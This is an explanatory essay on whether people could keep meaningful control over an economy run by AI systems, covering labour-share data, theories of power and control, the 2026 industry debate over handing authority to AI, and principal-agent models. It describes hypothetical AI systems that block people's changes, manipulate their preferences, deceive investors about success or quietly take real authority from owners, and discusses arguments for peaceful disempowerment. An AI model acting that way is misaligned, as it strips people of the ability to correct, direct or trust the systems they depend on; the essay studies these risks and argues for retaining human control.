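# Meaningful human control over economies run by AI systems

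## How people influence an economy now, and what changes when AI runs production

An AI-run economy is one in which AI systems do most of the work and make most decisions about production, investment and trade, regardless of who legally owns the firms. No such economy exists yet. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers study the prospect because people might lose their say over what firms make, and for whom, without anyone taking it by force. Human control would be meaningful if people could still change what the economy does. Holding the legal titles and offices that once gave them that power would not be enough.

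AI could take over labour, management or purchasing without taking over the other two. Labour covers tasks from welding to drafting contracts. Management decides what a firm makes, whom it hires, where it invests and which suppliers it uses. Purchasing is choosing what a household or firm buys. *Ascended Economy?*, a 2016 essay by Scott Alexander on the blog Slate Star Codex, illustrates all three with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The company replaces its inventor with a design algorithm, its workers with robots and its chief executive with software that runs the business. An automated investment fund then takes over the shares. Finally, the customers change, and batteries that once went into family cars go into trucks that haul raw materials. Alexander argues that an owner who cared only about profit would approve each of the early steps.

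Firms can automate some roles and leave others to people. In a ride-hailing company, software does much of the managing by matching drivers with passengers, while people do the driving. Alexander remarks that the Uber app is already an automated Uber, with offices and executives added on for things like public relations. In a factory full of robots under a human board, machines do the labor and people direct the firm. Software can also do the buying. When someone asks an AI assistant to order groceries, it spends that person's money to meet that person's wants, even if its recommendations influence the choice. When procurement software orders steel for a plant, it does the work of a purchasing manager, not a consumer. It would be new, however, for machines and the firms they run to account for much of the final demand that all other production serves.

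### Work, spending, ownership and law

People influence present-day economies through work, spending, ownership and lawmaking. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) list boycotts, strikes, shopping according to one's values, seeking jobs in some industries over others, and donations as deliberate forms of this influence. They think most of it is unintended. For example, millions of coffee purchases keep farmers, hauliers and baristas at work, though the buyers give them no orders and most of the workers took their jobs for their own reasons.

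Work gives people influence because firms need it and workers can withhold it, and because whoever carries out a decision uses some judgment in doing so. The usual measure is the labour share, the part of national income that workers receive as pay and benefits. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put it at 53.0% for the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Rebecca Crosby's *A new low for American workers* (2026) gives 63.9% for early 2000. It also gives 52.8% for the second quarter of 2026, which is below the reported record low. The bureau has presumably revised that quarter upward since, so differences of a few tenths of a point deserve little weight.

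The Commerce Department uses a different measure, pay and benefits as a share of all the income the economy generates. By that measure, workers received 49.6% in the third quarter of 2026, down from a peak of about 58% in 1970, and 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which they received less than half, according to *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy* (Hindustan Times, December 2026). Another estimate, from the International Labour Organization, puts the workers' share at 55.8% in the United States and about 53% worldwide, according to Ahmet Kıvanç's *Ücretin GSYH’deki payı Türkiye’de %34,5, dünyada %53* (2026).

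The same international table shows why the labour share is only a rough measure of influence. The share is 62.9% in Germany and 29.6% in Ireland, where multinational companies book large profits that raise total income and so lower the percentage that goes to pay. The gap doesn't show that Irish workers have half as much say as German ones.

Neither US government series still fits a premise of *Gradual Disempowerment*, that the US labour share has been remarkably stable at around 60% for over a century. The fall began in the 1970s and sped up in the 2000s. Economists point to cheap computing, globalisation, the rise of a few dominant firms and weaker unions rather than AI, though Loukas Karabarbounis, an economist at the University of Minnesota, told the newspaper that AI could already be playing a role, since some of the tasks it can do used to belong to highly paid workers. Part of the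 fall is due to accounting, because many partners in law firms and hedge funds now take their earnings as business profits, and the Commerce Department counts them that way. Elise Gould of the left-leaning Economic Policy Institute, who raises the accounting problem, still thinks the main reason is that workers lack the leverage to bid up their wages. If she is right, the labour share is some indication of power as well as income.

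Spending is the second channel. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of US gross domestic product, on the 2024 figure that Kulveit and colleagues use. The Commerce Department's figure for workers' pay and benefits is 49.6%, so even if workers spent all of it, consumption worth about a fifth of national income would have to come from profits, rent, interest, pensions, public benefits or borrowing. Household spending therefore need not fall in step with wages. But Kulveit and colleagues are surely right that most consumers have money mainly because they can do useful work. If wages disappeared, households would need property or public transfers to keep spending, and the spending channel would then depend on the other two channels.

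Ownership gives shareholders the right to choose a company's directors and a claim on its profits. Domestic corporate profits before tax reached a record 13.2% of US domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, compared with an average of 9% in the year before the pandemic. That figure understates what owners receive, because it leaves out the income of landlords, lenders and unincorporated businesses. Profits' share of income has risen partly because the most profitable companies employ few people. Alphabet, Google's parent, earned about six times as much as Walmart last year with fewer than a tenth as many employees. A good deal of the influence people once had through their jobs may therefore already have passed to shareholders, to the extent that shareholders can use it.

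Law acts on all the other channels. States enforce contracts and property rights, tax, set standards and break up monopolies. A review in The New York Review of Books draws on the American political scientist Charles Lindblom for the general rule that markets exist only under the protection of political authority. States are also customers, and in a passage quoted in First Things' *State and Market*, Lindblom calls the state the largest buyer in present-day market systems, with purchases ranging from highways to armies. No single percentage measures the influence of this channel, and Lindblom came to doubt how strong it is.

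### How little anyone directs an economy today

Nobody uses these channels to direct a market economy as a whole. No voter, shareholder or minister decides, for example, how much coffee a country will drink. Governments come closest, but Lindblom's 1982 article "The Market as Prison" argues that even they have much less freedom to act than their legal powers suggest.

The political theorist Colin Farrelly (2007), in *Lindblom on The Market As Prison*, explains that a government in a market economy has to induce firms to invest, hire or lower their prices because it cannot compel them. When it adopts a reform that makes business less attractive, firms hire fewer people and investors hold back or go abroad, which leads to unemployment and a sluggish economy. Lindblom calls this punishment automatic because it happens without anyone planning to retaliate. Parties that foresee it never propose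 the reform. Farrelly's example is doubling the minimum wage overnight, which some voters might like but no serious party would do, for fear of mass unemployment and capital flight. Lindblom concluded that no market society can be fully democratic, even though democracy has only ever arisen alongside markets.

Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business* applies Lindblom's phrase "privileged position of business" to the dealings between Elon Musk and the government of the German state of Brandenburg, where Tesla opened a very large factory. One factory can illustrate business influence, but it cannot show how often that influence decides policy. On Farrelly's reading, Lindblom thought the market represses change without stopping it completely. Farrelly treats this as a matter of degree and argues that a government should push a reform through when the likely benefits exceed the likely punishment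 by the market. Jason Draho, of the bank UBS, also expects pressure in the other direction, with "politics start[ing] to push back" if the workers' share of income keeps falling sharply.

An AI-run economy should be compared with today's economy, in which human influence is already partial, scattered and slow. No one steers the whole of production now, so it would not be an objection to AI-run production if no one could steer the whole of it either. The question is how much of their current influence people would lose, and through which channels.

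Lindblom's mechanism would probably change as well. The punishment he described consists of unemployment and lost investment. Once machines do most of the work, a government has fewer jobs to put at risk, so in that respect an AI-run economy might be easier to regulate than the present one. The loss of investment would remain, and it might happen sooner if software can move capital at once.

Automation would also remove many of the points at which people's purposes influence the economy, even if it left Lindblom's limits on government unchanged. In Alexander's example of a battery company before automation, the inventor believes in the good that technology can do, the workers want to support their families, the chief executive wants a yacht and the shareholders want to retire in comfort. Profit holds the company together, but people with their own purposes fill every post. An economy that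 nobody directs can still serve human purposes tolerably well if those purposes influence it at so many points.

### From the ascended economy to gradual disempowerment

Alexander used the term "ascended economy" for economic activity that drifts away from human control until no connection is left. He labelled the essay speculation; it grew out of his review of *The Age of Em*, a book by the economist Robin Hanson. He also raised two objections to the idea. The first companies arose to sell things to people and later ones to supply those companies, so every chain of demand should lead back to a human customer. Ownership should also lead back to people, since a human had to fund the first firm. Alexander accepted most of this. He thought humans would drop out only by accident, for instance if a hundred layers of firms lay between a mine and a consumer and each layer served the next slightly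 wrongly. As an example of this drift, he gave a scheme to float platforms halfway between New York and London so that traders could exploit the time light takes to cross the ocean, though it is hard to say whose needs that would meet. He did not expect an ascended economy to arrive, because he thought superintelligent AI would upset everything first.

Three years later, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, gave a reason why having human shareholders at the end of the chain might not keep people in control. Machine learning works best on goals that people can measure quickly, and wealth on paper is far easier to measure than effective control over resources. Christiano imagined investors who own shares in ever more profitable corporations and try to use the proceeds to do something in the world, but whose advisers manipulate them into believing they have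 succeeded. Much the same happens to consumers, voters and legislators, and people may never agree that things have gone wrong, since for a while they really are getting richer. He conceded that the early stages would look a lot like corporate lobbying or ordinary principal-agent problems, as in the world Lindblom described. The scenario is what Christiano expected if researchers failed to build AI systems that try to do what people want.

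Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose influence even if each AI system did what its designers intended. They call this process gradual disempowerment. Economies and states have served people largely because they depended on people's participation, so many small replacements of people by AI could add up to a loss of human influence without any seizure of power. They distinguish two outcomes, and growth figures could look excellent in both. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable or even grow richer, while a rising share of economic activity has nothing to do with them. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run firms outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and even necessities become hard to afford.

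If people still own all the money in the economy, and owners can make their firms do what they want, then demand ultimately comes from people and Alexander's objections hold. Kulveit and colleagues disagree with him because they expect at least one of these conditions to fail.

### How far firms had gone by autumn 2026

National accounts record pay, profits and output, but not whether a person or a program made a given decision, so they don't show how much decision-making has been delegated. In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, written in September, the economist Roger Myerson (2026) described AI in management as a threat still largely to come. He focuses on jobs that people could do from home during the pandemic, many of which guide decisions in large organisations. These workers take in digital information, apply their experience to it and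 send out text or data to guide others. With enough records of experts doing this, AI could in principle learn to do it too. Myerson fears that fewer people will direct larger organisations, which would concentrate human control without ending it. The Tribune reports that employers hired 5.4 million people in September 2026 and had about 7.5 million posts open, which suggests that they still needed people in great numbers. In the third quarter, output in the nonfarm business sector grew at an annual rate of 3.7% while hours worked rose by 0.1%. Early automation would produce this pattern, but so would better equipment or busier staff.

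## What it means to control an economy

Estimating how much influence people would lose in an AI-run economy requires a definition of control that also fits today's economy, so the definition must allow for degrees of control. Political scientists faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when they tried to compare people who all had some power.

### From power over people to control over outcomes

The American political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), wanted a definition precise enough to rank US senators by influence. He started from an intuition: A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not have done anyway. In one of Dahl's examples, a man on a street corner commands all the cars to keep to the right, and they do. The man has no power over the drivers, who would have kept right without him. A police officer at a junction who makes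 drivers turn off, when most of them would have gone straight on, does have power over them. Dahl expressed the difference as a subtraction of probabilities:

power of A over B = P(B does x, if A acts) − P(B does x, if A does not act)

The man on the corner scores 1 − 1 = 0, and the officer scores close to 1.

Max Weber's older definition of power, quoted beside Dahl's in Who Rules America's *studying power*, is a person's chance of getting their way even when others resist. Dahl's definition suits an AI-run economy better, because people could lose influence there without anyone resisting them. Dahl also thought a claim about power was incomplete unless it specified a scope (which of other people's actions someone can affect) and a base (the resources they use to do so). For example, a food minister may have great power by statute over which pesticides farmers spray, but none over what families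 cook. Similarly, a claim that people control the economy means little unless it specifies the outcome they control.

Dahl's A and B are people, groups or offices. Applying his definition to an economy means putting the economy in B's place and an outcome, such as how much beef a country eats, in the place of B's action. The resulting definition is too weak, because a population that could only stop all food deliveries would meet it by making an enormous difference to what it ate, yet could not get itself a better diet. People control an outcome over a range of two or more alternatives if the economy would deliver whichever one they chose. This is called counterfactual control because it depends on what would follow from choices that people mostly never make.

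Anyone who meets this condition also has power in Dahl's sense. Suppose the economy delivers whatever people choose with a probability of at least *r*, and the alternatives exclude one another. If people choose beef, they get beef with a probability of at least *r*. If they choose beans, they get beans with a probability of at least *r*, so they get beef with a probability of at most 1 − *r*. Choosing beef instead of beans therefore raises the probability of beef by at least *r* − (1 − *r*), or 2*r* − 1. When *r* is 0.9, the difference is at least 0.8. When *r* is 0.5, the guaranteed difference is zero, because a coin toss between beef and beans would match people's choice half the time regardless of what they chose.

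People's choices in turn depend on what they want. So people control an outcome if wanting something else would have led them to choose differently, and that choice would have changed the outcome. Either link can fail. If every party on the ballot supports the same farm policy, voters who want a different one can't vote for it. If they can vote for it but officials ignore the new minister, the policy doesn't change. AI systems could weaken the link between wants and choices by deciding which options people see.

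Four measures describe the degree of counterfactual control: how wide the range of alternatives is, how much people lose by making a change, how long the change takes and how reliably it happens. The unemployment that Lindblom expected to follow any reform unwelcome to business is one such loss. The measures don't add up to a single score. One country might be able to adopt almost any diet over twenty years, while another could switch between just two diets within a month. Which country has more control depends on what its people are likely to want.

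### A food supply run by AI, in four versions

Suppose AI systems run a country's whole food supply. They decide what to plant, drive the tractors and lorries, bargain with foreign sellers and stock the shops. Most people like beef, and they get plenty of it. In all four versions of this scenario below, people eat the same meals today. The versions differ in how people came to want those meals and in what would happen if they chose others.

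In an obedient food supply, the AI system carries out any instruction that land, climate and technology allow. If parliament votes to halve beef production, the system converts pasture to growing beans and vegetables, and within a couple of years the shops stock less beef and more of these crops. By the counterfactual test, people here have about as much control as anyone could have.

A blocking food supply gives people the diet they want but would prevent them from changing it. If they voted for less beef, delays and lost permits would keep the beef coming. Only one diet is available, so people are commanding what would happen anyway, like the man on the street corner. They may not notice for years. If there is a 5% chance each year that they come to want a different diet, the chance that they run into the block within twenty years is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. They would then discover that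 they had lost control on the day the system took over.

A persuading food supply fills every order, but it uses recipes, prices and recommendations to lead people to want whatever it can supply most easily. If we apply the counterfactual test only to people's choices, it gives the awkward result that they seem to be fully in control, because the economy would deliver any diet they chose.

We can resolve this by applying Dahl's definition a second time, with the AI system as A and the people as B. The system gets people to choose what they would not otherwise have chosen, so it has power over the people, who have power over the food. Control then belongs largely to the system, or to whoever set its aims. But not every outside influence on wants can destroy control, since parents, neighbours and advertisers all influence what people like to eat. Philosophers of autonomy often ask whether people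 would disown a want once they learned how they came to have it. This test is usable but imprecise, and a system that conceals its influence fails it more often than one that explains it.

A brittle food supply also follows instructions, but any change would cause a famine. Its managers may have saved money every year by cutting stocks and spare lorries, until the whole schedule depended on every delivery arriving as planned. Whether people can choose less beef then depends on what the choice includes. The system would deliver less beef, but it would not deliver less beef and enough to eat, which is what anyone voting for the change would want. It makes no practical difference whether the change is described as outside the range of available choices or as inside it with disastrous consequences. In both cases, legal authority over the supply is worth very little.

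### Rival accounts

The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued in *Responsibility and Control* (1998) that people can control what they do without having any alternative. In one of their examples, Sally is taking a driving lesson in a car with two sets of controls. She turns right for her own reasons. The instructor is happy with that, but would take over if she tried to turn left. Sally cannot make the car go anywhere else, yet she steers it, and she would be to blame if she turned into a pedestrian. Fischer and Ravizza call this guidance control, which requires the process behind an action to be the agent's own and to respond to reasons.

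A whole population has guidance control under the obedient food supply. It also has it under the blocking supply, because the block stays idle as long as people like beef, just as the instructor does. It has it under the brittle supply as well, since fear of famine is a reason and people respond to it. It lacks guidance control under the persuading supply, because the process that produces people's choices is no longer their own. Fischer and Ravizza wanted to show that people can be morally responsible even if physical laws allow only one future, so they didn't need to ask what Sally could do in next week's lesson. Guidance control is a good account of whether people are answerable for the dinner they have chosen. But in an economy that will run for decades, it also matters a great deal whether people could ever have a different dinner, and guidance control is a poor account of that.

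Engineers and lawyers more often use the phrase "meaningful human control". Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues (2024), in *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems*, say it comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, where the British campaign group Article 36 began promoting it in 2013. The group argued that a soldier who presses the fire button whenever a computer prompts him has no substantive control over the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, gave the phrase a philosophical basis by adapting guidance control into two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons that bear on the situation. Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system properly understands what it does, technically and morally.

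Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, explain tracking with a thermometer, whose mercury moves with the temperature and stays still when only the humidity changes. The blocking supply fails this test because it is like a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees in a room that happens to be at 20 degrees. The persuading supply is like a thermometer that secretly heats the room to match its own reading. The brittle supply also fails, because it has no acceptable response to a new reason, such as an outbreak of cattle disease.

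Tracking differs from the counterfactual account when people's reasons and their orders conflict. A system that refused to carry out a popular but poisonous farm policy would track the relevant moral reasons while overruling the voters. A system could even meet the tracking condition without anyone taking part in its decisions. Tracing adds a requirement that someone understand the system, which the counterfactual account lacks. This matters because people who don't understand a system can hardly know which alternatives it offers. But tracing requires only one such person, so a food supply could pass even if everyone depended on the single engineer who understood it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add that nobody should bear more responsibility than their authority and ability to control the system allow. The brittle food supply would fail this requirement, because the food minister would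 have the authority and take the blame without being able to control it.

In *Republicanism* (1997), the political philosopher Philip Pettit argues that one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices at will, without having to respect their interests, whether or not it ever does so. A slave with a kind master is therefore still dominated. By this definition, the blocking supply dominates people even in years when it blocks nothing, and the persuading supply dominates them every day. Famine under the brittle supply would be closer to a natural hazard than to domination, unless somebody had built in the danger or used it as a threat.

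Pettit's account also gives reason to doubt that people control a supply system just because it obeys them. An AI system that feeds a country and has always followed instructions may still be able to disobey. If only its own disposition keeps it obedient, people depend on it as they would on a kind master. The counterfactual account can accommodate this worry only through its measure of reliability, which is how sure people can be that the system will keep obeying.

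The most recent of these accounts starts from what people want to achieve and leaves open whether they must control AI to achieve it. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals, excluding foregone conclusions, and to achieve them reliably. The exclusion deals with the man on the street corner. They list four requirements:

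- People can set goals and later reset them.
- A working loop senses what is happening, decides what to do and intervenes.
- There is enough capacity to cope with whatever gets in the way, which they call requisite variety.
- The parts of the system pursue goals that fit together.

People can't reset their goals under the blocking supply. Under the persuading supply, they achieve goals that someone else has largely set. The brittle supply lacks requisite variety, meaning that it has too few possible responses to handle the range of disturbances it could face, so a drought could cause the famine as easily as a vote could.

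Chin and colleagues add that control exists at different levels, and that people can lose it at a lower level while keeping it at a higher one. For example, people who can't choose their diet may still control whether they eat at all. Chin and colleagues also argue that people can lose control without any AI system gaining it. The brittle supply is a clear case, because the software has no more control over the menu than the voters do.

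The table shows whether people have control in each version or, in Pettit's row, whether they are free from domination.

| Account | Obedient | Blocking | Persuading | Brittle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual control | Yes | No | Over the food, but the AI system controls their choices | Very little |
| Guidance control (Fischer and Ravizza) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tracking and tracing (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven) | Yes, if orders reflect good reasons and someone understands the system | No, unless good reasons justify the block | Doubtful | No |
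| Non-domination (Pettit) | Only if something prevents disobedience | No | No | Yes, unless someone exploits the danger |
| Setting and getting goals (Chin and colleagues) | Yes | No | Doubtful | Over being fed, until something changes |

The accounts disagree partly because they address different questions: who deserves blame, whether a machine is fit to use, and who is at whose mercy. Counterfactual control directly addresses whether people could still change what an economy does. It has to be combined with Pettit's account of what keeps a system obedient and with tracing, which covers who understands the system.

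### Three ways to lose power

Losing control can also harm people in different ways. The philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024). In domination, AI systems have illegitimate power over people. Legitimate power doesn't count, so a basketball coach doesn't disempower players who have agreed to the training. In incapacitation, AI systems undermine people's ability to get food and shelter, form relationships and build a good life. In disenfranchisement, humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

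Some of these can occur without the others. Under the blocking supply, people eat well, so they aren't incapacitated, but they have lost their say over national food policy and live under a power they can't challenge. The brittle supply could incapacitate people even though no one has usurped power. Bales doesn't count shaping people's preferences as disenfranchisement, though he thinks it raises similar issues.

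Bales wrote about takeover, in which AI systems actively seize power. He concluded that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require extremely strong AI systems, a prospect he considers speculative. His categories also apply to gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on AI systems seizing power, so Bales's doubts about takeover don't count directly against it.

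### Whose control?

Bales defines disenfranchisement as something that happens to humanity as a whole. If a dictator directed every AI system in the economy, a human would still be deciding the course of civilisation, so humanity would not be disenfranchised under this definition, even if everyone else objected. The counterfactual account has the same gap unless it specifies which people it means. In the obedient food supply example, one owner could pass every test while choosing what everyone else ate.

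The gap closes if one asks which groups could settle the matter. A group is a decisive coalition if its agreement is enough to settle a collective decision. In a referendum on beef with 30 million voters, any 15,000,001 who agree form a decisive coalition, although a single vote almost never changes the result. If one shareholder controls the company that runs the food supply and no law restrains the company, that shareholder is a decisive coalition of one. People also hold control at different levels. In most countries now, each household fully controls what it buys, but no household has a noticeable effect on national production.

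AI leaders raised the same concern in 2026. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, warned in September of two ways AI could go very badly: people could lose control of the future to AI, or power could end up with a single person or company. Measures against one danger can worsen the other. For example, restricting powerful AI to a few trusted firms might make it easier to supervise, but would also make those firms very hard to oppose. According to EconoTimes' *AI Leaders Debate Whether Humans Can Keep Control of Society’s Future* (2026), the AI scholar Gary Marcus complained that ordinary people have little say over which potentially dangerous AI products companies release. His complaint is about the present, when humans still manage AI systems.

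### Does control matter if the outcomes are good?

Everyone under the blocking food supply eats what they like. Someone who cares only about outcomes has no reason to object until people want something else, and perhaps not even then, if the system's choices would be better for them than their own. In late November 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies publicly argued about a version of this view.

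*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 25 November 2026) cites unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, who said that some employees of the AI company Anthropic think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. As Mills describes their reasoning, once AI has proved better than people at curing illness or averting disasters, it would be unreasonable, and perhaps wrong, for people to insist on staying in charge. Supporters argue that people should likewise do little or no driving if statistics show that software is safer. Mills also cites a 2024 essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described a possible future economy where AI systems distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in people, on a basis that could derive from human values. Such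 an economy might track human reasons closely, but whether people controlled it would depend on whether they could change the basis for those rewards after seeing the results.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. In the post, which NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* prints in full, he recalls that defenders of autocracy have claimed for millennia that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. Even if they were right, he argues, society should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security, and he applies the same argument to government by AI. He expects automating particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, to save many lives, but thinks people may want to limit automation where it would eliminate too many jobs or where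 AI systems would build their successors without meaningful supervision.

Amodei's rivals put a similar value on control. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote on 22 November that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* reports that Altman said earlier that month that curing cancer in return for losing all agency and control would be "a terrible sales pitch". Amodei accused some of them of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products as everyone else. None of the named executives defended handing over government, so the exchange did little to test the case for it.

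Amodei's distinction between governing and doing tasks is difficult to apply to an economy, because running one consists largely of tasks. AI systems that price steel, schedule lorries or choose next year's crops are not governing anybody. Yet if AI systems did all of these tasks, an elected government could keep every legal power it has now but have few ways to use them. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, describes how this might happen in OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay that gives his own views. His example is a company whose AI systems do the research, negotiate the contracts, allocate the capital and run the factories, and do it better than rivals that still employ people. If human involvement only slows the firm down, its managers and owners have a strong incentive to withdraw, and competition pushes other firms to do the same, without anyone deciding that AI should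 govern.

According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball thinks many people in the industry privately expect this outcome. He told a Harvard audience that they agree on it because it seems inevitable to them, not because they think it is good. In *Handing over humanity* (2026), Teslo reports a similar remark from an engineer at a large AI company, who said that rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome but was better than everyone dying. Both remarks are predictions that people will be unable to keep control, not arguments that control is unimportant.

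OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, published on 30 November, treats that prediction as a reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. It warns that even a perfectly aligned system could be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding, in a passage quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*. If such a system ran the food supply, it might obey every order, but people would no longer know which orders were worth giving. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism*, doubts that any AI company has a workable alternative to handing over control, other than not building superintelligence.

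Control is not always worth having. Abbink and colleagues warn against overrating it, and note that a self-driving car, unlike a human driver, can't be drunk. Chin and colleagues cite the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who points out that self-control is usually good but control over others often isn't, with slavery as the plainest example. If some AI systems turned out to have interests of their own, complete control over them might be wrong. Daniela Vacek replied to Nyholm that people should want limited but considerable control over AI.

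Some writers defend peaceful disempowerment, in which humans lose most of their share of wealth, prestige and decision-making without violence and without becoming poor. They compare this to what happened to landowning aristocrats during the Industrial Revolution, who lost their dominance over a century or two while many of them grew richer by investing in industry. They argue on moral grounds that what an entity is made of should not decide whether it may own property or help to shape the future. In their view, people should be willing to let AI systems with minds as sophisticated as their own take over, as parents accept that their children will. They also argue that AI systems would have less reason to rebel if they could pursue their aims lawfully, but accept that caution makes sense at first, because people have far more experience with children than with AI.

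The moral argument depends on whether AI systems have experiences or preferences that matter morally, which nobody has established. Even if they do, the argument only supports giving them a share of influence. Letting the human share shrink to almost nothing would need further justification. Ball defends human control with what he calls human chauvinism, the view that people are entitled to go on directing civilisation because they built it. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI* objects that this doesn't explain what makes human direction valuable. The objection seems fair, since people who built something won't necessarily run it well.

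A better reason to keep control is that people may be wrong about the outcome, or may change their minds about it. In an essay published in Bulgarian as *Изкуственият интелект може да ни направи по-богати от всякога*, the journalist Ezra Klein imagines offering Americans a button that would make China far more powerful than the United States and Americans richer than ever. They would get cheap energy, new medicines and a life without work, but they could never regain control. Even someone who cares only about outcomes should hesitate to press the button, because doing so would remove the means of correcting a mistake.

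In Bales's terms, peaceful disempowerment is disenfranchisement without incapacitation. Whether it is also domination depends on what would stop AI systems from taking more. Defenders of peaceful disempowerment assume that the law would keep protecting human lives and property. It did so for the British aristocracy, which kept much of its wealth long after it lost its political dominance. But Russian landowners lost their estates in 1917, when they no longer had the power to prevent it.

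## Whether owners can direct firms that AI manages

The owners of an AI-managed firm have formal authority over it, meaning the legal right to decide what it does. But someone else can hold real authority, meaning effective power over decisions. Economists have long studied how owners lose real authority to human managers, and much of their analysis also applies to AI managers.

### From the shareholder to the software

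In 1986 the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart defined ownership of an asset, such as a factory, as the right to decide what to do with it in situations that contracts don't cover. They called this power residual control rights. It matters because no contract covers everything that might happen. Suppose a battery company rents an AI manager from a software developer. The contract sets the fee and the reports the manager must file, but nobody foresaw that a mine would offer cheap lithium in return for a ten-year commitment. By Grossman and Hart's definition, the company's owners have the right to accept or refuse the offer.

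That right is worth little to owners who never hear of the offer or can't act together. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means argued that shares in America's largest companies had spread among so many people that hardly any of them had the votes to replace the directors, or enough money at stake to make trying worthwhile. As a result, managers who owned little of a company ran it. They called this the separation of ownership from control.

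Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, describe weak oversight at each level of a firm. Shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often approve their divisions' projects without much scrutiny. An AI system adds another level at the bottom. In the battery company, it might screen hundreds of lithium suppliers and show the chief executive three. The chief executive, who has forty approvals to get through by noon, signs. The board sees only a quarterly total for raw materials, in papers that the same system drafted. The shareholders elect directors and vote on mergers and charter changes, but not on lithium suppliers. The AI system has in effect chosen the supplier, even though everyone has followed the rules.

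Replacing the chief executive with software would shorten the chain again, since the board could instruct the AI system directly. It could also remove a conflict of interest, because software has no use for personal luxuries. Owners would probably still find it easier to get profit than anything else, because nearly all shareholders want profit and accountants can measure it. A shareholder who wants the company to supply family cars instead of trucks has to persuade the others and then check whether the firm complied.

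### How an owner can keep the title and lose the decision

Aghion and Tirole's model has an owner, an agent who works for the owner, and several possible projects that look alike until someone investigates them. Some would do real damage, so neither party wants to pick one blindly. The owner learns what the projects are worth with probability *E*, and the agent does so with probability *e*. The owner's best project is worth *B* to the owner. The agent's favourite project is worth *aB* to the owner on average, where *a* measures how far their interests agree and lies between 0 and 1. There are three possible outcomes:

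- With probability *E*, the owner is informed, chooses the best project and gets *B*.
- With probability (1 − *E*)*e*, only the agent is informed. The owner approves the agent's proposal and gets *aB* on average.
- Otherwise nobody is informed, no project goes ahead and the owner gets nothing.

Before subtracting the cost of the owner's effort, the expected benefit is therefore *B*[*E* + (1 − *E*)*ea*].

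If an owner knows the trade, with *E* = 0.6 and *e* = 0.9, the owner makes 60% of the decisions, the agent makes 36%, and the benefit is *B*(0.6 + 0.36*a*). If an AI system manages a firm that its owner barely understands, with *E* = 0.02 and *e* = 0.99, the owner has the same legal title, but the agent makes 97% of the decisions and the benefit is *B*(0.02 + 0.97*a*).

| Agreement of interests (*a*) | Informed owner (*E* = 0.6, *e* = 0.9) | Uninformed owner (*E* = 0.02, *e* = 0.99) |
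|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96*B* | 0.99*B* |
| 0.9 | 0.92*B* | 0.89*B* |
| 0.5 | 0.78*B* | 0.51*B* |
| 0.1 | 0.64*B* | 0.12*B* |

The informed owner does tolerably well even with a self-serving agent, but the uninformed owner's result depends almost entirely on *a*. Ignoring the effort saved by not becoming informed, the uninformed owner does better than the informed one only if *a* is above about 0.95.

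Owners in this model can have good reason to stay uninformed. Approving the agent's proposal is better than guessing, and they gain less from checking more often as the agent improves. The value of a little more checking is proportional to 1 − *ea*. If *a* is 0.9, that value falls from 0.19*B* to 0.11*B* when *e* rises from 0.9 to 0.99. But the model assumes that the owner knows *a*. With *e* at 0.99, an owner who believed *a* was 0.9 when it was 0.1 would value extra checking at 0.11*B* although it was worth 0.90*B*.

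Owners keep counterfactual control only if the AI manager would serve whatever aims they later adopted. Agreement today also isn't enough, since *a* equals 1 in the blocking food supply until people want a different diet.

Aghion and Tirole argue that owners are less informed when they have too many decisions to follow, too little time for each, and many co-owners who share the gains from checking. Someone with a thousandth of the shares gets a thousandth of the benefit of an investigation but may have to pay for all of it. AI managers would probably make the first two problems worse. But human agents put less effort into finding good projects when they expect the boss to overrule them, which gives the boss a reason to intervene less. AI managers need not reduce their effort in this way, so they might be easier to supervise in this respect.

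Legal title also has some value for an owner who knows very little. If one of the projects would lose money, the owner can refuse to approve anything until the agent rules that project out. This works only if the owner can verify the agent's evidence, such as a signed price quotation.

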